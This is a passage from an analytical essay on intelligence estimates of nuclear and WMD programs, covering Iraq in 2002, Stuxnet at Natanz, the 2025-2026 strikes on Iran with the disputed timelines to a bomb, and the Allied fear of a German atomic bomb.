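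Much of the dispute confused whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge with whether Iraq had bought them for one. Every agency agreed that they could work, but that did not show why Iraq wanted them. Analysts also treated Iraq's use of front companies as a sign of nuclear intent, although UN sanctions also barred Iraq from importing the tubes for rockets. Iraq would have hidden the purchase either way, so the secrecy had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave analysts almost no reason to favor one explanation over the other.

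The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the aluminum tubes were for rockets and that Iraq had ended its enrichment work in 1991. Iraqi engineers had demanded such precise tubes partly because their rockets were inaccurate and they feared their superiors. Some evidence fitted this account poorly, since just before the war Iraq was accepting cruder, locally made tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy the precise ones abroad. The Survey Group attributed this to bureaucratic confusion and fear, which is plausible but hard to prove.

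### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

From early 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball by the Americans, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Germans refused to give the Americans direct access to him, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports of his claims by September 2001. US agencies had previously judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that it had them, mostly because of his claims.

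Nobody had properly vetted Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency saw itself as a conduit and left the checking to analysts, who found him credible because his story was detailed and fitted what they already believed. His reports then made them surer of those beliefs. Jervis raises the possibility that the story fitted so well because Curveball had researched it on the internet.

Three other sources seemed to back him up, with one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts used it in the NIE. Another took back his story in October 2003.

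There were plenty of warnings about Curveball himself. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of what he said. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories took, but analysts suggested Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying the images.

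The doubts about Curveball stayed mostly among CIA officers and did not appear as a dissent in the NIE's key judgments. On 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims to the UN Security Council, the American who had met Curveball repeated his concerns in an email. An official told a colleague who questioned using Curveball in the speech that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". Nobody told Powell about the doubts. The Iraq Survey Group found no mobile laboratories. American forces had captured two trailers that the CIA at first called probable biological weapons plants, but they were for making hydrogen. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, though it had kept a plant for making more until 1996, when UNSCOM supervised the plant's demolition.

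### Uranium from Niger and stocks of poison gas

A foreign intelligence service told the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002 that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract. He also said that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he took to mean uranium. INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, called the African claims "highly dubious". Iraq already had about 500 tons of uranium concentrate and low-enriched uranium under IAEA inspection, so it had little reason to risk getting caught buying more.

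The uranium claim was in the body of the NIE but not in its key judgments, and only the Department of Energy gave it much weight. It became famous because Bush repeated a British version of it in his State of the Union address in January 2003. By then the State Department had held copies of the supposed contract papers for three months, and INR had warned that they might be fakes, but the CIA had not examined them. When the IAEA examined them, it immediately recognized them as forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991, and found a record of its embassy in Nairobi turning down an offer of uranium in 2001. When Jervis wrote, British intelligence still stood by its own claim but had not released its evidence.

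The agencies estimated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, "much of it added in the last year", but admitted in the same sentence that they had "little specific information" on the stockpile. The key judgments record no dissent. Analysts relied partly on sightings of special tanker trucks at suspicious sites. Iraq had used such trucks with chemical weapons during the Gulf War, but it could also have used them around conventional munitions or for routine work. According to Jervis, Curveball's claims about biological weapons also made the chemical analysts more certain, because a government making one kind of banned weapon seemed likely to be making others.

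The Iraq Survey Group found no substantial chemical stocks and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production after 1991. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had come across about 5,000 chemical munitions in Iraq. These dated from before 1991 and many were corroded, unlike the growing arsenal that the agencies had described.

The version released to the public was more confident than the classified one. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs", but the CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left out "We judge that". On chemical weapons, Kerr's *Contrasting Views on Iraq's WMD* records that the public version said Iraq "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons".

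### Why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in the summer of 1991, but hid this from inspectors. It then lied for four years about what it had owned. When UNSCOM later asked what had happened to particular stocks, Iraq often could not document its answers, and inspectors had good reason to doubt its word.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that continued denial kept UN sanctions on Iraq in place, but each new confession showed that Saddam's government had lied before and made the UN less likely to lift them. She also finds that Saddam had trouble controlling his officials. In August 1995 he ordered them to cooperate fully with the inspectors, but they kept behaving as if they had something to hide, according to a Belfer Center notice for a seminar she gave, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*.

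Jervis collects some of the reasons from postwar interviews and captured records. Scientists could not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to tell him. Officials withheld records of chemical attacks on Iran because they feared lawsuits. Saddam thought the United States might use inspections to find and assassinate him, and he wanted Iran to keep believing he had WMD. Few analysts would have believed these explanations before the war.

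When UN inspectors returned in November 2002, they could test particular claims, as at Kumchang-ri, though they could not prove that a country the size of California had no weapons anywhere. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were for rockets and that the Niger papers were fakes, and UN inspectors found nothing at what American analysts had thought was a key biological weapons site.

### What the inquiries blamed

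The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that the agencies suffered from "group think", poor analysis and too few sources. It also described a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new judgments on old ones and forgot how uncertain the old ones were. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published the same month, likewise blamed the system rather than political leaders. Butler thought it "odd" that British agencies showed so little interest in reconsidering their judgments when UN inspectors kept finding nothing.

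The WMD Commission accepted that it was reasonable for the agencies to start by assuming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, given its history of using chemical weapons and deceiving inspectors. But it criticized analysts for becoming so sure of this that they demanded proof that Iraq did not have them. They read missing evidence as successful concealment, so almost nothing could have changed their minds. When Iraq said that the aluminum tubes it had sought were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

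The British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, found that neither the intelligence chiefs nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons. It also found that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. Chilcot was therefore harder on the politicians than Butler had been.

### Political pressure, reasoning or overcorrection?

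Many people think the agencies told Bush what he wanted to hear. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) gives a general reason to suspect this. Leaders committed to a controversial policy gain a lot when intelligence agencies publicly endorse it, because people assume the agencies know secrets. The timing also looks suspicious. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that the agencies' public assessments were fairly reasonable until 2002 and then suddenly changed, which is hard to explain by long-standing faults in the system.

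The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and every analyst it asked denied having changed a judgment because of it. Such denials are weak evidence, since few people would admit to bending to pressure or even notice themselves doing it. When Senate staff told Richard Kerr, who had led an internal CIA review, that they could not find any analysts who felt pushed, he replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you." The commission also reported that the Department of Energy's representative at the drafting meetings denied any pressure but conceded that the department had not wanted to say just before a war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its program.

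Jervis has better evidence against pressure as the main cause. Apparently every foreign intelligence service, including those of countries that opposed the war, believed that Iraq had active WMD programs. The alarm over mobile laboratories began in 2000 and the mistake about the tubes in early 2001, before the push for war. The agencies also resisted the White House when senior officials repeatedly pressed them to find that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. They kept answering that there was no good evidence of it. Pressure probably mattered most after the NIE, when the inspectors were finding nothing and the agencies did not reassess. Jervis suspects that by then people knew that nobody in power wanted a reassessment.

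In his view the agencies failed mainly because their conclusion was plausible. Saddam had built these weapons before, had used some of them, and was obstructing inspectors despite the great harm this did to his country. Analysts interpreted each ambiguous report in light of this history and then counted it as further evidence. They seldom asked what evidence they should see if Iraq had restarted its programs. For instance, a centrifuge plant needs many parts besides rotors, and there was little sign that Iraq was looking for them. INR's skeptics also relied on plausibility, doubting the Niger story largely because they thought Iraq would expect to get caught.

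Underestimating Iraq's arsenal in 1991 made it easier for analysts to overestimate it in 2002. The political scientist Cullen Nutt argues that an agency that has recently suffered a serious false negative will accept weaker evidence the next time, while one that has suffered a false positive will demand more (reviewed in Bakich 2019, *Article Review 119*). Nutt tested this on American and Israeli judgments of Libya and Syria rather than on the 2002 estimate. He attributes the CIA's low confidence in a Syrian weapons program in 2007 to its embarrassment over Iraq. His theory also fits well with the fears of analysts in 2002, who, the National Intelligence Council later observed, had worried they might "again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

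Overcorrection alone doesn't adequately explain the 2003 error, however, because the agencies remained cautious about Iraq's nuclear program for nine years after being surprised in 1991. They changed their minds when the tubes were discovered. The attacks of September 11, 2001, which they had also failed to foresee, may have made them more willing to do so, but Bakich points out that the attacks didn't make them less skeptical about Saddam's links to al-Qaeda. Foreign intelligence services agreed with them about the program, but that doesn't show whether the cause was overcorrection or ordinary reasoning, because those services had all missed Iraq's program in 1991 too.

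The most likely account combines the three explanations. Iraq's record made it plausible that it still had weapons programs, and analysts who remembered 1991 could easily explain away missing or contrary evidence. Bad information about the tubes and from Curveball then turned suspicion into a firm judgment. Political pressure did less to create the belief than to make it sound certain and discourage anyone from revisiting it.

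### How much of the error was avoidable?

Jervis believes that even flawless analysts should have concluded in 2002 that Iraq probably had active WMD programs, though with less confidence than the real analysts had. They could not responsibly have said the programs had ended. The WMD Commission thought the agencies could have come "much closer" to the truth, but did not expect them to uncover what only a handful of Iraqis knew.

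Some invented numbers show how Jervis could be right. Suppose Iraq's history alone justified an 80 percent chance that it still had a biological weapons program, which is odds of 4:1. If an analyst believes Curveball's reports are ten times as likely if a program exists as if it doesn't, the odds rise to 40:1, or about 98 percent. An analyst who throws out the reports returns to 80 percent, which is a much better estimate but still favors the wrong conclusion that Iraq had a program.

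His argument is weaker for the nuclear program. The commission found that without the tubes the remaining evidence was not persuasive, and INR reached much the same conclusion in 2002 with the same information as the other agencies. If those agencies had checked the tubes against Iraq's own rockets, they could have dropped the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, though they still would not have known that the program had ended in 1991. This avoidable mistake mattered more than the others because nuclear weapons were the most frightening part of the case for war.

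The UN inspections also count against Jervis's conclusion. Between November 2002 and March 2003, inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections and found no active program. In the invented example, suppose that a fruitless search of a suspected biological site is half as likely if Iraq has a program as if it has none. One such search lowers the chance that Iraq has a program from 80 to 67 percent, and three independent ones lower it to 33 percent. Real searches are not independent, because a government that can hide equipment from one team can often hide it from the next. Even so, the agencies had much better reasons for doubt in March 2003 than in October 2002.

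More doubt about Iraq's weapons might not have stopped the invasion. Bush later said that he would have gone to war even if he had known the truth about them, and Jervis largely believes him. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (Stieb 2023) describes a continuing disagreement among historians about how far fear of WMD drove the decision. But Jervis doubts that Powell, many Democrats in Congress and many Labour members of the British Parliament would have supported the war if they had known how little Iraq had. Without their support, Bush would have found it harder to start the war.

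## What did sabotage and air strikes on Iran assume, and what did they achieve?

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, the National Intelligence Council changed how it wrote estimates. The agencies that collected intelligence had to formally review any of their sources used in an estimate, and analysts had to explain terms like "high confidence". The best-known estimate to come out of these changes was the November 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, which opened with the judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003.

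### The 2007 estimate and its reception

In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA then found that Iran had failed for years to report nuclear material and facilities, though it had no evidence at the time linking them to weapons. Treverton (2013), in *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a case study for the CIA, recounts that a nearly final draft of the estimate in June 2007 repeated the agencies' 2005 conclusion that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. The agencies then received new intelligence and started over. They checked whether Iran had planted it, and added an annex on other ways to interpret it. The finished estimate was 140 pages long and had 1,500 source notes.

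If the new judgment was right, the agencies had taken almost four years to notice that the weapons work had stopped. They were not sure they would notice quickly if it resumed.

The agency heads approved the estimate on 27 November, expecting it to stay secret. They put the halt in the first sentence because their new rules required them to draw attention to changed judgments, and because they were writing for officials who knew Iran was still enriching uranium. Within days President Bush decided to release the key judgments. He expected them to leak, and members of Congress would have compared them with the published conclusions of 2005.

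Most people took the first sentence to mean that Iran was no longer a nuclear threat. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush complained that other governments lost interest in new sanctions, and wondered whether the agencies had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake over Iraq. James Phillips of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (2008) that the public summary left out the evidence for the reversal.

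Henry Kissinger raised a more useful objection to the agencies' view that Iran had stopped mainly because of international pressure after its secret work came to light. He pointed out that the United States had just invaded two of Iran's neighbors, and Iran might have stopped because it feared being next. If so, it might restart once American forces were tied down in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Treverton concludes that the main judgment held up. Intelligence chiefs repeated it until at least early 2012, and new information tended to support it. Those reviewing the judgment were mostly the same agencies that had made it, but the IAEA also came to believe that Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003. Israel and some outside experts contend that Iran secretly kept important parts of the program. Treverton's main criticism is that the key judgments never made clear that the supply of fissile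 material, rather than weapon design, would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. Policymakers wanted to know how worried to be about Iran's nuclear work as a whole, but the agencies began with the part that had stopped.

### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage the centrifuges at Natanz. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry Stuxnet in on a removable drive, perhaps without knowing it. It took over the equipment that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. About once a month, it ran the motors much too fast for a few minutes, or slowed them sharply for somewhat longer, and then returned them to normal. Centrifuges can fly apart if they spin too fast and can become unbalanced if they slow down. Stuxnet also switched off warnings and showed the operators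 readings it had recorded during normal running, so they saw nothing wrong.

In November 2009 the IAEA reported 8,692 centrifuges at Natanz, the most up to then. Over the next few months Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The damage was concentrated in one unit of 18 cascades, each a linked set of 164 centrifuges. Twelve of these cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009, but only six were in November. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18.

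Up to 10 percent of these centrifuges broke each year even without sabotage. Losing 1,000 within a few months exceeded a normal year's breakage, but operators could still plausibly blame bad parts. Albright and his colleagues had only circumstantial evidence that Stuxnet was responsible. Stuxnet's code contained the centrifuges' normal speed and a top speed close to the one that would break their rotors, but nobody outside Iran could confirm that Natanz used the motor controls that Stuxnet attacked. Ahmadinejad did admit that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

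Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose despite the damage. Production totals in the IAEA's quarterly reports work out to about 85 kilograms a month from August to October 2009, and about 115 kilograms a month from late November 2009 to late January 2010. By 2011 output had reached about 150 kilograms a month, though *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to produce that much.

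### Did Stuxnet delay Iran?

In 2012 David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* that internal Obama administration estimates put the delay from American cyberattacks at 18 months to two years. But Albright's institute had concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium, as quoted by Iran Times.

Ivanka Barzashka was even more skeptical, arguing in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of damage was inconclusive and that Stuxnet may have helped Iran on balance. Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), thought the effect on enrichment was small and temporary. He concluded that serious cyberattacks on industrial plants are harder than people assume, which favors strong states over weak ones. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca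 Slayton estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, but that both sides valued what was at stake far above what they spent.

Much of the dispute is about whether to compare Iran's output after the attack with its output before, or with what it would have produced without Stuxnet. Output was higher after the attack than before, which suggests no delay. But Iran was adding centrifuges throughout 2009, so output might have risen faster without Stuxnet. Nobody outside Iran knows how fast, so an official who assumed rapid growth could honestly claim a long delay.

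The institute also suggested that losing 1,000 centrifuges might matter more than it seemed, because Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in total. Iran had already installed about 9,000 and lost another 1,000 or so to ordinary breakage, which would have left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. On those figures, the centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed equaled 20 to 50 percent of those Iran could still build. But by late 2013 Iran had installed about 18,000 centrifuges of this type, so the estimated limit was too low. A delay of up to two years is hard to reconcile with that growth and with the steady rise in output. Stuxnet probably delayed expansion at one plant by some months.

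Saboteurs struck Natanz again in July 2020, when an explosion and fire destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Another explosion in April 2021 cut the power and damaged centrifuges. Within a week of the second attack, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time. Earlier that year, it had stopped letting the IAEA monitor centrifuge production, under a law its parliament passed after the assassination of the scientist who had led the pre-2003 weapons work. Iran might have taken both steps eventually, but it presented them as responses to attacks, and they made its program more dangerous and harder to monitor.

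### What the United States and Israel believed in June 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She said its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003, though pressure on him to do so had probably grown. US intelligence agencies had not changed their assessment by 21 June, the day President Trump ordered the US strikes. An intelligence summary written that day for the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no indication that Iran had decided to build a bomb, CBS News reported in *One U.S. report assessed Iran was 3 to 8 months from nuclear*.

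According to Just Security's *Why War?*, Israeli intelligence believed that Iran had decided to rush toward a weapon after Israel crippled Iran's ally Hezbollah in the fall of 2024. The Israeli military said that Iranian scientists were secretly developing every component of a bomb, and that Iran would soon reach "the point of no return".

The United States and Israel had much of the same intelligence. According to CSIS, by March 2024 both reportedly knew that Iran was doing computer modeling and experiments with explosives and neutrons that could shorten the time needed to build a crude bomb. US officials still held that weaponization had not resumed, but they quietly dropped their usual public statement that Iran was not doing the key work for a testable device. In October 2024 Israel bombed a building at the Parchin military site where it suspected Iran was doing explosives research. By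 February 2025 the two countries had apparently detected a team of Iranian scientists exploring a cruder design that could be built faster.

They also agreed that Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium grew by almost half between February and May 2025, from about 275 to 409 kilograms. The IAEA considers about 42 kilograms of this material enough for one bomb if it is enriched further.

Some of the public argument came from the different ways officials measured the time to a bomb.

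| Estimate in June 2025 | Time needed | What Iran would have |
|---|---|---|
| General Michael Kurilla, US Central Command | 1 week | Uranium for one simple weapon |
| Kurilla | 3 weeks | Uranium for ten weapons |
| Mossad | 15 days | A crude nuclear device |
| Summary for the Joint Chiefs | 3 to 8 months | A nuclear device, barring technical or logistical delays |

Kurilla's figures and the Joint Chiefs' summary can all be true, because his covered only the uranium. All of these estimates also count from the moment Iran decides to go ahead. Gabbard's June statement that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months, if they decide to finalize the assembly" was therefore compatible with her March testimony. Many people thought she had reversed herself, and the timing looked bad because Trump had just publicly called her wrong.

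Mossad's 15-day estimate is harder to explain by definitions alone. US agencies allowed one to two weeks for enrichment, which would leave a few days, or none, to build even a crude device. Mossad must therefore have believed that most of the other parts were ready or almost ready. Whether Iran had those parts, and whether anyone had authorized the work, were questions of fact, although Just Security argues that the dispute was mainly about interpreting agreed facts.

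CIA Director John Ratcliffe thought it mattered little that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. He compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards down the field and surely wanted to score. The comparison is reasonable for enrichment, where Iran had done almost all the work. It is less convincing for weaponization, because Iran had been within a few weeks of having enough uranium for a bomb since about 2022 and, as far as US agencies could tell, had not taken the remaining steps.

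Even if Iran was not close to a bomb, Israel had other reasons to attack when it did. It estimated that Iran's arsenal would grow from about 2,500 ballistic missiles to 8,000 within two years, and Iran's allies in the region were unusually weak. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, notes that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence showing that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said during the war that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

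The evidence made public since then does not settle whether Iran was building a bomb. Israel may have had better sources inside Iran than anyone else, but it has not released enough for outsiders to check its claim. Iran has not produced a bomb since June 2025, but that could be because the strikes stopped it or because it was not building one.

### How much damage did the June strikes do?

Israel began bombing on 13 June, shortly before a planned sixth round of nuclear talks between Iran and the United States. It hit Natanz and other nuclear sites and killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. But it had no bombs that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which is deep under a mountain. On 22 June seven US B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired about two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran kept much of its enriched uranium in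 tunnels.

Trump declared the sites "obliterated". Within two weeks officials had given at least five different accounts of how much time the strikes had gained.

| Source | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked 24 June | "Maybe a few months" | Setback to the program |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
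| Gabbard | "Years" | Time to rebuild the three sites |
| Grossi | A "matter of months" | Time until Iran could resume some enrichment |
| Pentagon, 2 July | One to two years | Setback to the program |

Gabbard and Grossi can both be right, because Iran could run a few cascades long before it rebuilt three industrial sites. The Israeli commission's estimate of "many years" applied only if Iran did not regain access to its nuclear material.

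Officials also changed what they meant by success. Vice President JD Vance acknowledged on 23 June that the United States did not know whether it had destroyed Iran's highly enriched uranium. He and Secretary of State Marco Rubio then argued that this uncertainty hardly mattered, because Iran had lost its plant for turning uranium gas into the metal a bomb requires. Losing the plant was a real obstacle, but Iran could try to build a smaller one in secret.

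Some of the disagreement was about physical damage. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact and that Iran had moved some of its uranium before the strikes (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025, *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear*). Grossi considered it "extremely unlikely" that centrifuges at the three sites had survived, because vibration easily destroys them. Later reporting has supported his view of those sites, though Iran may have had thousands more centrifuges in storage. The agency's early report, which it rated low confidence, may have been wrong about the centrifuges but roughly right about how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program.

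Analysts could see craters and collapsed buildings from above, but they had to infer what had happened underground. Even clear images were ambiguous. A satellite photographed trucks at Fordow three days before the US strike. The company that took the pictures thought some of the trucks were carrying dirt to seal the tunnel entrances, while other experts suspected they were taking uranium away. CSIS analysts noted in July that Iran seemed to be repairing the Isfahan tunnels, but might be staging the activity for satellites.

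In two CSIS scenarios, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for a bomb depended on how much enriched uranium it had left. If it still had its whole stock, it could install new cascades and produce that material in roughly one to three months. If it had lost everything enriched to 20 percent or more, it would need at least six to twelve months. Both estimates leave out the time to build the bomb and assume that Iran had thousands of undeclared centrifuges, though nobody outside Iran knew how many there were.

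### Iran's timeline after the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. US officials said they were fighting to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but most American strikes hit missiles, air defenses and other conventional forces. Israel struck some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. The two sides agreed to a truce on 7 April.

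In early May 2026 Reuters reported that US agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Published versions of the report differ on the earlier estimates. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, carries a summary of the report by Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) that puts the estimate at nine months before the June 2025 war and a year afterward. According to the full Reuters text, which Arab News published as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), the agencies thought before the war that Iran could probably enrich the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes they put it at about nine months to a year.

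The mistake probably came from the phrase "back to about nine months to a year", which gives a range for the new estimate. Middle East Eye (2026) wrote "from about nine months to a year", which makes nine months seem like the old estimate and a year like the new one. The correct earlier estimate is three to six months, which also fits the three to eight months in the Joint Chiefs' summary.

On the mistaken reading, the strikes added about three months to Iran's timeline, but on the correct one they added three to nine, or six if one compares the middles of the two ranges. On either reading, nine months to a year is the total time Iran would need, and the strikes added only part of it. A gain of three to nine months is close to what the Defense Intelligence Agency first reported and well below the Pentagon's estimate of one to two years.

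The estimate measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb once its leaders decided to, so the unchanged figure also does not mean that Iran had been kept from a bomb for another ten months. If Iran had secretly rebuilt equipment during that time, the estimate should have become shorter, so either Iran had made little progress or the agencies had not detected that progress.

Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst who led assessments of Iran's program, was not surprised that the war had changed so little. As far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places that American bombs could not reach. The delay could be longer than the agencies think. Rubio argued that destroying Iran's air defenses made it harder for Iran to protect a rush to a bomb. Albright said that killing experienced scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work,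 though analysts find the effect of losing a scientist harder to estimate than the number of centrifuges.

Khamenei's death created another uncertainty, because US agencies had relied for years on the judgment that he had not authorized a weapon, and someone else would now make that decision. By July the United States was striking Iran again, and its intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). US agencies do not appear to have released a newer estimate of how long Iran would need to make a bomb.

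### What inspectors can no longer see

Before the June 2025 war, IAEA inspectors regularly measured Iran's enriched uranium at its declared sites. Iran has not let them back into any of the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed. The only Iranian site they have inspected recently is the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel and was never the main worry, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

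The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Its own guidelines say it should check such material every month. Grossi believes that a large share, perhaps half, was in the Isfahan tunnels, but he cannot confirm it. One bomb would need about 42 kilograms, so inspectors could find 90 percent of the uranium and still not be able to rule out that Iran had enough for a bomb somewhere else.

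The inspectors also lost track of an enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think it may be in the tunnels that the United States bombed. If Israel had attacked a few days later, inspectors might at least have recorded where the plant was and whether it was running.

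Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It also worried that others might misuse what inspectors learned, and complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program. Later that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). As with Iraq's aluminum tubes, secrecy is weak evidence of purpose. Iran may be hiding uranium for a bomb, as critics can reasonably suspect, but a government that only wanted to keep its uranium as a bargaining chip would also hide it from countries that had bombed it twice.

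After the strike on Osirak, Iraq moved its bomb effort to places that inspectors did not visit. Israel suspects Iran is doing something similar at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz where Israel believes Iran has stored advanced centrifuges and some of its enriched uranium. In July 2026 Trump said the United States would probably attack the site "pretty soon". By September the Pentagon was hurrying to test weapons that might reach deeper than the bombs it used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026).

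Ben-Yishai (2026) reports in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges moving into the mountain since the fall of 2025. He argues that an attack would still require proof of nuclear activity there. It is hard to tell through a hundred meters of rock whether centrifuges are in storage or enriching uranium, but inspectors could check in a day if Iran let them in.

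## How often did states misread a rival as racing, or miss a race under way?

Even a thorough inspection of a single site cannot show how fast a country is moving toward a new weapon, or whether it is trying to get there first. American governments had to make those judgments many times between 1939 and the end of the Cold War. They saw one race that did not exist, exaggerated two others, and missed or misjudged the timing of several more.

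### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. By the summer of 1940 Germany had occupied some of Europe's best physics laboratories and a Norwegian plant that was the only large producer of heavy water. A reactor that uses heavy water to slow its neutrons can run on natural uranium and make plutonium. Many American scientists assumed that Germany was ahead, which drove them "almost to panic", according to a history by Vince Houghton that Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues discuss in *Book Review Roundtable*. Their fear was the main reason the United States began the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb.

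Between October 1942 and February 1944 the Allies sent three commando raids and 140 B-17 bombers to keep Norway's heavy water from Germany. The first raid failed when its gliders crashed, and none of the men aboard survived. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the production equipment, but the Germans restored production within months. The bombers killed about 20 civilians in November 1943. Three months later saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany, killing 14 Norwegians.

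Germany was not racing. In 1942 its army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research back to civilian scientists, whose experimental reactor never sustained a chain reaction. The attacks on heavy water probably set back that reactor, but they did not delay a bomb, because Germany was not building one.

In November 1944 Alsos, an American mission of scientists and soldiers that followed the invading Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg that convinced its members Germany would not get a bomb. Allied suspicion still took time to fade. In December an American agent carrying a pistol attended a lecture in Zurich by Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. The agent decided that Germany had no advanced program and did not shoot him. The following spring Alsos confirmed that German work was still basic research.

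There had been earlier signs. British codebreakers read thousands of German messages without finding a bomb program, and German physicists were still publishing on subjects that the United States censored. General Leslie Groves, who ran both the Manhattan Project and its intelligence effort, suspected that Germany allowed the publications to deceive. The CIA reasoned similarly about Iraq's rockets sixty years later.

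Joshua Rovner, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, thinks Groves's error was reasonable. The Allies were already fighting to destroy the Nazi regime, so they lost little by chasing a program that did not exist, while missing a real one could have been disastrous. That seems right, although the pursuit harmed Norwegians. But this reasoning does not justify the same suspicion in peacetime, when acting on a false positive can start a war.

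In a review included by Jackson and colleagues, Timothy McDonnell notes that work on the Manhattan Project continued at the same pace after the discovery in Strasbourg, while officials' main concern shifted to the Soviet Union. The United States was also still fighting Japan. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have quit for reasons of conscience after learning that Germany had no bomb. The United States had started the program because it mistakenly believed it was in a race with Germany, and the program then gave the Soviet Union a good reason to hurry.

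### The Soviet test of 1949

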